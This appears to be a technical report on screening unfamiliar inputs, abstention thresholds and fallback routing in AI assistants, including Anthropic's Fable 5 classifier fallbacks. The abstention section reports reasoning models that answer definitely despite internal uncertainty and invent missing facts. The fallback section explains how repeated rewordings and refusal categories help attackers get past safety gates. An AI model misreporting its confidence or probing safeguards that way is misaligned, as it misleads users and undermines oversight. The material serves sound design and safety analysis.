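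Claude's main advantage is that it needed no out-of-scope examples, whereas RoBERTa was trained on 250. The bank could also add an intent by editing the prompt. But Claude typically took 981 milliseconds per request, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa, so it would far exceed IBM's limit.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these scores measure the wrong things. MSP and energy measure whether the classifier is unsure which familiar category to choose, and distance scores measure whether its internal representation of the input is unusual, but neither measures whether the input came from outside the training distribution.

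In one experiment, an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was then tested on dogs, it represented them almost identically to cats, because nothing in its training had required it to tell the two apart. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

The opposite error is to stop familiar inputs that are merely ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, so classifiers are unsure of the label. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based scores could distinguish these photographs from images of new categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The customer with the retirement account has the same problem.

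A model can also answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. A scan from a new hospital may look different but show the same disease in a way the model recognises. Li and colleagues report that confidence scores failed to separate two sets of sentence pairs, MultiNLI and SNLI, with an FPR@95 above 95%. Yet both sets pose the same task with the same three labels, so a model trained on MultiNLI may answer much of SNLI correctly. The detector failed if the developer's aim is to exclude everything untested, but perhaps not if the aim is to avoid wrong answers.

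*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) leaves distance out of its estimate of the chance of error because distance predicts errors in only some new settings. In others, the model answers distant inputs easily or makes confident errors on nearby ones.

Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on business documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Memos were labeled unfamiliar in the test, but the familiar examples used to set up the detector also included memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from those examples and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

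The corrected tests still support much of the critique. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar documents or images could separate them from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples did as well. Li and colleagues improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points, on average, by keeping only the parts of the representation that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, but the best parts for one set of unfamiliar images worked poorly for another. The representation often contains the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but familiar inputs alone aren't enough to determine which parts contain it.

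### Giving the detector examples of unfamiliar inputs

A natural way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train the model to make low-confidence predictions on examples of them. Li and colleagues found that this usually improved detection of new categories but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, because the model also learned to make low-confidence predictions on inputs it should have handled.

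A classifier with an "anything else" category can still miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble a known class more than they resemble the category's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

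A language model can supply more relevant examples. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to name 20 look-alikes for each ImageNet category. Using models that score how well an image matches any written label, they flagged images that matched the look-alikes better than the real categories. Averaged over eight models, the FPR@95 on their mislabelled images was 58.6%, compared with 74.6% for a general list of words chosen to be far from every ImageNet category. With the correct labels, it would have been 13.8%. The general list worked much better on plants, where 1.2% got through, compared with 40.4% for the look-alikes.

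The bank could similarly ask a language model for requests that resemble each supported intent but that the assistant can't fulfil. These would probably include "Reverse my last transfer". Part of the unlisted class would then be listed, but the detector would still have to catch whatever the language model missed.

Larger models also help. Li and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new categories, and found that even the largest had more than 5% "irreducible" error, meaning that no score based on its representation could exceed an AUROC of 95%. Rozumnyi and colleagues later reached 96.2% with EVA02-L on a slightly cleaned version of the familiar images, so the limit depends on the model's representation. But EVA02-L had probably seen many of the "new" categories before, because it had also trained on the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD's images come.

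### What the impossibility results rule out

A one-dimensional example, adapted from Li and colleagues, shows why familiar data alone isn't enough to determine whether an input is unfamiliar. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs are equally common. An input arrives at −3, which is rare among familiar inputs.

- If unfamiliar inputs follow the same curve centred on 2, the input is about 3,000 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar.
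- If their curve is centred on −2, it is about 55 times as likely to be unfamiliar.

The familiar data are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help. The right decision depends on where the unfamiliar inputs come from.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) generalise this kind of difficulty, extending their 2022 results. They call detection "learnable" if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can do this for all possible combinations. Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is one obstacle, but they also prove that detection can be unlearnable without overlap.

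*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that unfamiliar inputs can be detected if every one of them is more than some known distance τ from every familiar input. A detector can then accept only inputs within τ of a familiar example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly blocks fewer familiar ones as examples fill the familiar region.

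The number of examples needed can be enormous. A square ten times as wide as τ contains 100 squares of width τ, but the equivalent region in the 384 dimensions that Xu and colleagues use contains 10³⁸⁴ cells of that width. Real requests occupy a tiny part of that space, which is presumably why such detectors work. The fixed gap is a harder condition to meet. Sports questions plausibly have such a gap around them, but the request to reverse a transfer does not.

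These theorems rule out a detector that works against everything, and Fang and colleagues say that different situations need different algorithms. A detector could still work against the particular unfamiliar inputs a bank receives. The bank has to test it on those inputs, because a detector that catches sports questions may still miss unsupported banking requests.

### Where a detector is still useful

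Detectors can screen out inputs that are very unlike those the model is meant to handle, such as gibberish or the wrong type of document. When the familiar data was 100 categories of small photographs, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) let through 0.01% of handwritten digits but 60.1% of photographs from a similar collection with different categories.

These detectors also suit assistants with a fixed list of services. If an out-of-scope request gets past the detector, the assistant always picks the wrong service because none on the list is right, so the unfamiliar requests are largely the ones it would get wrong. The developer should still train and test the detector on unsupported requests from the same business.

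A third use is choosing which inputs people should review. Larson and colleagues note that a company can learn from out-of-scope requests which services to add next. A reviewer who reads the 100 strangest requests each day doesn't block anyone, so false alarms waste only the reviewer's time.

Like the model's confidence, unfamiliarity is a poor signal of danger, because a weapons question can closely resemble the biology in the training data.

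### One strange input or a changed stream

When a detector flags a single input, the system can refuse, ask the user to rephrase, or pass the request to a person. A different kind of check looks for drift, a change in the inputs as a whole that can occur even when no single input is strange.

Suppose 2% of the bank's requests normally report a lost card, so a window of 50 requests contains one on average. One morning a window contains eight. If nothing had changed, a count that high would occur less than once in 100,000 windows. Each report is familiar and the assistant handles it well, so a detector that scores inputs one at a time would flag none of them.

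A chi-squared test can catch the change by comparing the number of requests assigned to each intent with the expected number. In Saeed and colleagues' experiments, such a test caught 95–99% of changes in the category mix that confidence and distance monitors missed.

Gradual changes call for a running total. The CUSUM method, short for cumulative sum, updates a total S after each input:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + u_t − k)

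Here u_t is the input's unfamiliarity score, scaled to average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in normal traffic, and k is a small allowance for chance variation. Suppose k is 0.5 and the average score rises to 1 after the bank redesigns its app. The total then grows by about 0.5 per request and passes an alarm level of 10 after roughly 20 requests, even though each request may be well within the threshold for single inputs.

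A detector that is too weak to judge single inputs can still reveal drift. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and only 35% of unfamiliar ones, as the best detector for EVA02-L did on the mislabelled photographs. It would normally flag about 50 inputs in 1,000. If a tenth of the traffic became unfamiliar, it would flag about 80, more than four standard deviations above normal. The bank would know that something had changed, though more than half of the flagged inputs would still be familiar.

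Frequent checking produces false alarms, so Saeed and colleagues use simulations to set alarm levels so that at most 5% of unchanged streams would trigger an alarm. After an alarm, their system applies a stricter threshold to every input. The alarm doesn't show which inputs are bad or whether accuracy has fallen, so the developer also needs to label a fresh sample and test the model on it. In the bank's case, the alarm should prompt someone to look for a fraud or a data breach while the assistant keeps cancelling cards.

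## Abstaining where the model is likely to be wrong

A model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. A developer concerned mainly with wrong answers can therefore estimate the chance of error directly and have the system abstain when that chance is too high. For example, a bank's assistant might answer a question about overdraft fees if its answer is probably right, and otherwise reply "I don't know."

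### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerned pattern-recognition systems. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs c and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p, while abstaining costs c. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, so the system should answer only when:

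p ≥ 1 − c

If the bank thinks an abstention is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. When a system chooses between two options, the likelier one is always at least 50% likely to be right, so the system gains nothing from abstaining if an abstention is at least half as bad as a wrong answer.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) express the same rule as exam marks. A right answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering has at least as high an expected score as abstaining when the probability of being right, p, is at least λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 9 points again requires 90% confidence.

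Like the cost formula for dangerous requests, Chow's rule requires a true probability, which a model can only estimate. Suppose the assistant is right only 80% of the time when it reports 92% confidence. With c at 0.1, it should answer under the rule, but the average loss from those answers is twice the loss from abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, so a system could require more confidence before choosing a class it tends to be overconfident about.

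The cost c can also be hard to state. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that must decide when to hand over to the driver. Few people could say how many unnecessary handovers are as bad as one mistake. A developer may find it easier to set a maximum error rate and answer as many inputs as possible within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the "bounded-improvement model".

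### The risk-coverage curve

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk, the error rate among the answered inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named this the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

Suppose the bank collects 500 questions with known answers, has the assistant answer all of them, and sorts its answers from most to least confident.

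| Coverage | Questions answered | Errors | Error rate among answers | Error rate in the last 100 added |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 40% | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 60% | 300 | 18 | 6.0% | 12% |
| 80% | 400 | 42 | 10.5% | 24% |
| 100% | 500 | 90 | 18.0% | 48% |

The last two columns show why a cost and an error target can lead to different decisions. With a target of 10%, the bank could answer 300 questions, because the easy questions offset the risky ones and keep the average error rate at 6%. With an abstention cost of 0.1, it should stop at 200, because the next 100 answers would add 12 errors, at a cost of 12, while abstaining on those questions would cost only 10.

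### Certifying a threshold

The 6% error rate comes from only 300 answers, and the true rate could be higher. Before relying on the threshold, the bank can calculate an upper confidence bound. The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the error rate b at which 18 or fewer errors in 300 answers would happen just 10% of the time:

Σ_{j=0}^{18} C(300, j) b^j (1 − b)^{300−j} = 0.10

The solution is about 8.2%, a one-sided 90% bound. The threshold therefore meets a 10% target but not a 7% target, although the observed rate is below both.

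*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) also allows a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. This bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate, where n is the number of answers and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Here it gives 12.2%, so the same threshold would fail the 10% target. The exact bound is usually worth the extra computation, especially when n is small.

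A bank that tries many thresholds has more chances to be misled by a lucky result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with this by fixing the order of the tests in advance:

1. The developer collects a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training, and records the model's confidence and whether it was right on each.
2. The developer chooses a target error rate and an acceptable chance, δ, of missing it.
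3. Without looking at the calibration results, the developer lists candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive.
4. The developer tests them in that order and stops at the first whose upper bound exceeds the target.
5. The system uses the last threshold that passed.

In the bank's example, with δ at 10%, the bounds for the first four thresholds are 3.8%, 5.2%, 8.2% and 12.7%. A 10% target therefore allows 60% coverage, and a 7% target allows 40%. Because the procedure tests the thresholds in a fixed order, it can choose a bad one only if it passes the first bad one it reaches. The chance of that is at most δ, however many thresholds are on the list.

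Dong and Shinnou instead divide δ among all the candidates and keep the most permissive one that passes. With five candidates, each needs a 98% bound. The bound for 18 errors in 300 then rises to about 9.5%, which still passes the 10% target. With 50 candidates, it rises to about 11% and fails. The method's advantage is that a single unlucky failure at a strict threshold doesn't end the search.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a binary-search version on an image classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. They used about 5,000 calibration images and accepted a 0.1% chance that the error rate would exceed the target. With a 1% target, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a 5% target, it answered 96.0% and was wrong on 4.86%.

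Certifying a low error rate requires a lot of labelled data. Even if the assistant makes no mistakes, the bank needs about 2,300 answered questions to certify an error rate below 0.1% with 90% confidence.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set for a different purpose, to limit the probability that the set of possible answers it outputs leaves out the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls this probability miscoverage.

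In a common version, each option's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to it. The developer records the right answer's score for each calibration example. For 90% coverage with 500 examples, the developer uses the 451st smallest score as the cut-off. For a new input, the set contains every option whose score is no higher than the cut-off. The set usually contains one option when the model is confident and several when it is unsure.

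Conformal prediction can produce a set of possible answers to each question, with a guarantee that, on average, at least 90% of the sets contain the right answer. A system could answer only when the set has exactly one option and abstain otherwise. But the guarantee is an average over all questions, including those on which the system abstains. Suppose that 1,000 questions produce 500 single-option sets, and that 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the right answer. If all 100 misses are among the single-option sets, the system is wrong on 20% of the questions it answers, though the guarantee holds. A developer who cares about the error rate among answered questions should certify that rate directly.

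### When live inputs differ from the calibration set

Both kinds of guarantee assume that live inputs and calibration examples are "exchangeable", as they would be if the calibration examples had been picked at random from a pool containing both. A bank may break this assumption when it launches a new product, enters a new country or attracts younger customers.

The SHIFT-JEV study by Saeed and colleagues measured what happens then. They tested two sizes of Qwen3 model that choose from a list of options, training each size three times. Of the ten changed settings, three involved new subjects, two changed how often each category occurred, one included requests that fitted no listed category, and four altered the list of options. One of those four removed the right option, which made every answer wrong, so they reported it separately. The other nine settings and three training runs gave 27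 tests for each model size, with a target error rate of 10%.

| Method | Small model: tests over 10% | Small model: coverage / error | Larger model: tests over 10% | Larger model: coverage / error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 15 | 43% / 16.0% | 5 | 56% / 7.7% |
| Conformal sets, answering only if one option remains | 14 | 54% / 24.5% | 9 | 74% / 12.1% |
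| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 | 38% / 6.4% | 3 | 56% / 4.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 | 33% / 5.2% | 6 | 60% / 6.2% |

The learned score predicts errors from several signals, including the gap between the two likeliest options and the number of options. Within each setting, it separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the highest probability did. It missed the target less often, probably because its threshold transferred better between settings, since a 60% probability means something different with 77 options than with two.

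The full system also checks the format and consistency of the model's output, and applies a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs. These additions made little difference overall. The tests share questions, so small differences between the counts mean little.

In some settings, no threshold could have made the small model's decisions reliable. It classified only 19% of customers' banking requests correctly when choosing among 77 categories. On those requests and on a set of financial tweets, 30–60% of its decisions were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about. When the right option was missing from the list, the full system abstained on only about 40% of the questions.

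Lowering the target to 5% didn't solve the problem either. The full system never exceeded that target, but only because it usually failed to certify any threshold and abstained on almost everything.

Saeed and colleagues certified one threshold on ordinary data and another on two unfamiliar datasets, then always used the stricter of the two. This rule produced the fewest violations, three for the small model and two for the larger one, but the larger model's coverage fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. They found the rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

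Monitors based on confidence also missed at least 99% of changes in how often each category of news article appeared. The chi-squared test detected these changes after about 36 inputs on average when the change was complete. Its false-alarm rate was 6% for the small model and 10% for the larger one, above the intended 5%.

These changes didn't lower accuracy, but similar ones could invalidate a certified threshold. Suppose the bank's assistant is wrong on 2% of the card questions it answers and 20% of the mortgage questions. If 90% of its answers concern cards and the rest concern mortgages, its overall error rate is 3.8%. If a change in interest rates raises the mortgage share to half, the overall rate rises to 11%, even though its error rate on each subject hasn't changed.

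Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm helps only sometimes. When the inputs changed to exam questions, the switch reduced the share of simulated streams that exceeded the 10% target from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On customer requests that often fitted no listed category, it raised the share from 20% to 38% for the small model. The switch cut coverage from 14% to 5% without making the remaining answers safer.

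Labelling examples from the new setting and certifying a new threshold is more dependable, but a small sample may not be enough. Saeed and colleagues, using one training run per model, adapted the models to new settings and recertified them with 160 labelled examples per setting. The larger model answered 67% of the customer requests, with an error rate of 3.5%. It answered only 7.3% of the financial tweets, about 22, and was wrong on 27% of those.

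### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An image classifier produces a probability for each category, but a language model writes free text, so the developer has to choose a measure of confidence.

Token probabilities are the signal of likely error that takes the least extra computation, because the model already assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word it writes. The developer can use the average or the lowest of these probabilities. However, a low probability may only mean that the model could have worded the same answer differently.

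Repeated sampling avoids some of this problem. The developer asks the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing, then calculating −Σ q ln q, where q is each group's share of the answers. If four of five answers give one day for a transfer and the other gives three, the entropy is 0.50. If all five give different times, it is 1.61. Repeated sampling takes several times as much computation for each question.

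The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, or use answers marked as right or wrong to train a probe like those that screen for dangerous requests.

A stronger measure of uncertainty can make a large difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested three models on three sets of factual questions. When the system used token probabilities to decide which answers to withhold, an average of 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, the average was 85% at the same coverage. The ranking can change with the task. In the maths tests by Yang and colleagues, the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 on their 0-to-1 scale, and semantic entropy with five answers scored 0.75.

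A model's stated confidence can far exceed its accuracy on hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, stated confidence for Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 89% and typically differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100. The models hardly changed how often they abstained, even when the instructions told them to use their confidence to decide. Applying Chow's rule outside the model, to the confidence it stated, improved every model's score at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

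But all ten scores remained below zero, the score a system would get by abstaining on every question. With confidence this inflated, using the stated confidence directly as p is a mistake. A certified threshold can still work, because it requires only that higher confidence generally goes with fewer errors. If answers given with 95% confidence are right only half the time, the calibration set will show it.

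### Questions without a definite answer

A customer may ask how much medicine to give a dog without mentioning its weight. The question has no definite answer without the weight, so the model should point out that it is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack information, some rest on false premises, and others concern matters that are unknown or depend on opinion.

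In a test of 20 models, size had little effect on how well they abstained. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical dataset.

Training models to reason made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. This happened even in maths and science, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved. When necessary facts were removed from a maths problem, the models often invented them and solved the completed problem. Giving s1.1 more time to reason improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

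The models often seemed to detect the problem. Their reasoning expressed more uncertainty than their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution but fail to indicate this in their answers.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards are partly responsible, and Chow's rule shows how they could be. If a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, then c equals 1, because errors and abstentions are penalized equally. The rule is then to answer whenever p ≥ 0, which is always, so these rewards give the model no incentive to abstain.

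The evidence on reasoning comes mainly from two pairs of models, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. All the models are now old. The language model that judged the responses agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so some scores are probably wrong. A developer can easily try a system prompt that describes when to abstain, which helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

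### What training to abstain improves

A developer can train a model to abstain by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and giving "I don't know" a score in between. Such training often reduces errors, but fewer errors don't prove that the model has become better at deciding when to abstain, because it may have become better at answering or may just abstain more.

Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by comparing methods at the same coverage. Let r₀ be the error rate before any abstention and k the coverage. The error rate among answers is then:

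r = r₀/k − A − ((1 − k)/k) × D

Here D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. A is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and after training it abstains on 30 of the 100. If it would have gotten 24 of those 30 wrong, D is 24/30, or 80%, and 16 errors remain among the 70 answers, an error rate of 22.9%. If training also corrects a net five of those answers, 11 errors remain and the error rate falls to 15.7%, but this further drop doesn't come from better abstention.

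TruthRL trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained model declined to answer were ones the original model got wrong. Using semantic entropy to decide when the original model should abstain, without retraining it, gave 84.6%. The TruthRL model still made fewer errors when both answered the same share of questions, because training had improved its answers.

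Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly, then used a separate probe to decide which answers to withhold. At matched coverage, this method's mean error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models, so the results show that separate training is competitive but not always best.

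The separate probe is easier to adjust because a developer can change the coverage by moving its threshold. Changing TruthRL's behaviour requires more training, and even that may not work. Zhang and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, for which an ideal model would answer only when it was at least 25%, 50% and 75% confident, respectively. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage differed by less than five percentage points across the three rewards.

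Training for accuracy can also weaken a model's own confidence signals, particularly in Llama 3.1. A probe refitted after training weakened less. The developer should therefore measure confidence again and certify a new threshold after every round of training.

Yang and colleagues found a clearer benefit from training models to decide when to abstain, but their models had to decide before attempting an answer. On maths questions, averaged over three runs, reinforcement learning scored 0.84–0.85, compared with 0.62–0.73 for probes and separate adapters that left the original model unchanged. The models trained with reinforcement learning also solved problems as well as before. Training on bare labels was much riskier, and one model trained this way kept only 13% of its original maths performance.

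The two sets of results are compatible. Yang and colleagues' trained model barely beat a method that measured agreement among five finished answers, but it did far better than untrained methods that considered only the question. If the system can generate an answer before deciding whether to show it, a good external measure of confidence may be enough. Training the model to decide when to abstain is more useful when even one attempt takes a lot of time or computation, as it might for an agent that would work for hours before failing.

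### Groups that gain less from abstention

A certified threshold limits the average error rate, but the rate can be much higher for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets on which models learn misleading shortcuts. In one, models judge whether one sentence follows from another and tend to rely on words such as "not".

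As coverage on that dataset fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour, abstaining lowered accuracy for the worst group. On the other three datasets, including chest X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

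Abstention can harm a group when the model is confidently wrong about it. Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. A threshold removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for group A and −0.25 for group B. The system answers only when its confidence is at least 1 on this scale.

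| | Accuracy at full coverage | Coverage with the threshold | Accuracy with the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Group B | 40% | 33% | 32% |

If group B makes up a tenth of the inputs, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91%. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that abstention was working well. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetrical curves like these, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

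One remedy is to improve the model before adding abstention, by training it to reduce the error of whichever group is doing worst. In tests, this brought the groups' accuracies closer together. Abstention then consistently helped the worst-performing groups, at a rate close to what they would get if abstentions fell evenly across groups. This training requires a group label for each example, which developers often don't have.

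Another remedy is to certify a separate threshold for each group, as "Mondrian" conformal methods do. The system then has to know which group each live input belongs to, which may not be clear from a photograph or a typed question. Dividing the calibration set also leaves less evidence for each group. With a 10% target, 18 errors in 300 answers would pass, but three errors in 50 would not, because the upper bound on the error rate is then 12.9%, even though the observed rate is 6% in both cases. A small group may therefore need a stricter threshold even if the model serves it equally well.

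Separate thresholds can't help group B, because the model's most confident answers about that group are its least accurate. The procedure would certify no threshold, so the system would abstain on everyone in group B. They would no longer receive wrong answers from it, but they would depend entirely on whoever handles the unanswered cases.

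## Refusing an excluded input or sending it to a weaker model

When a gate flags an input, the system usually has to respond before a person can review it. It can refuse, give a limited answer, or fall back (send the request to another model).

### What each response costs and reveals

A refusal gives the user no answer, but it is clear, and the user can try another tool. A limited answer is better when only part of a request is a problem, as with the customer who asked about diabetes and lunch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) grades the model on "safe completion", meaning that its response and actions stay within policy, so a careful partial answer can score as well as a refusal. However, users may not notice what a partial answer leaves out.

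How much a fallback hurts the user depends on how much worse the other model is at the user's task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% on a coding benchmark and Opus 5 scored 70.0%, so a programmer might hardly notice the switch. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the scores were 52.6% and 29.0%, so a scientist's success rate would fall by almost half. Fallbacks can also interrupt work. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some of Fable 5's false blocks stopped sessions in the middle of a task.

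A refusal or a notice that the model has switched also helps anyone probing the gate, because it shows immediately which attempts failed. Suppose a gate catches 99% of the rewordings of a forbidden request, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 rewordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and someone who tries 300 has a 95% chance.

A limited answer reveals less to an attacker than a refusal, because a vague reply could result from the policy or from the model's limited knowledge. The attacker has to judge the quality of each answer, which may take expertise they lack. An answer the developer has secretly weakened reveals the least, but it misleads every honest user the gate flags by mistake.

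### Fable 5's fallback, step by step

At launch, Fable 5 sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released stronger Opus models, which have their own fallbacks. The routes below come from Anthropic's help pages for Fable 5 and 5.1 and from its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Flagged subject | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
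|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback; Opus 5 has its own safeguards |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No restriction of this kind |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | No recommended fallback | Blocked | Blocked |

In Anthropic's apps, a fallback from Fable 5 works as follows:

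1. A classifier flags the request, or something else in the conversation, and stops Fable 5 from answering.
2. The app runs the same request on the Opus model for that subject.
3. The user sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user chooses Fable 5 again.
5. If the user switches back, the original request may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before retrying.

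The Opus model can also block the request, because it has its own safeguards. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

Fable 5's API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests, refuses excluded inputs by default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the program receives a normal response instead of an error, with a refusal marker and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". The category helps honest developers find the cause of the refusal, but it also gives attackers a hint about which classifier to target.

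A customer can opt in to automatic fallback, using either the model Anthropic recommends for the category or a list of up to three permitted models. If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends further requests in the conversation straight to the weaker model. This avoids paying for repeated blocks, but the weaker model also answers harmless follow-up questions.

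A classifier may also fire when Fable 5 has already written part of an answer. If the answer is streaming to the user, the fallback model continues from what Fable 5 wrote. Otherwise, the API discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts again.

### Who pays for a block

Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable 5 has written anything, including those about biology. It doesn't charge for requests blocked at that stage for cybersecurity or general harms. If the block comes after an answer has begun, the customer pays for the input and whatever the model has written, regardless of category. Anthropic charges separately for the fallback model's answer.

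Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and both Opus models cost half as much. Suppose a customer sends 100,000 tokens of documents and gets a 2,000-token answer, with no discount for text that a model has already processed.

| Outcome | Fable 5 charge | Opus charge | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5 answers | $1.10 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Biology block, then Opus 5 answers | $1.00 | $0.55 | $1.55 |
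| Cybersecurity block, then Opus 4.8 answers | $0 | $0.55 | $0.55 |

A biologist whom the classifier blocks by mistake pays 41% more than usual for a weaker model's answer. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a partial remedy. Each model has its own cache of processed text, so when a long conversation moves to a second model, the whole conversation has to be cached again. The credit removes that extra cost but doesn't refund the blocked request.

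Charging for blocked requests only weakly deters short probes. An attacker who sends 100,000 blocked biology requests of 1,000 tokens each would pay about $1,000, which is little for a state weapons programme. The charge should matter more to a distillation operation that sends long requests from thousands of accounts.

### Whether the weaker model is weak enough

Sending an excluded input to a weaker model is safe only if that model can't provide the harmful help itself. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic makes a more limited claim about Opus 5, that it "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user". This doesn't establish that sending inputs to Opus 5 is safe, because a model can give less help than Fable 5 and still give too much.

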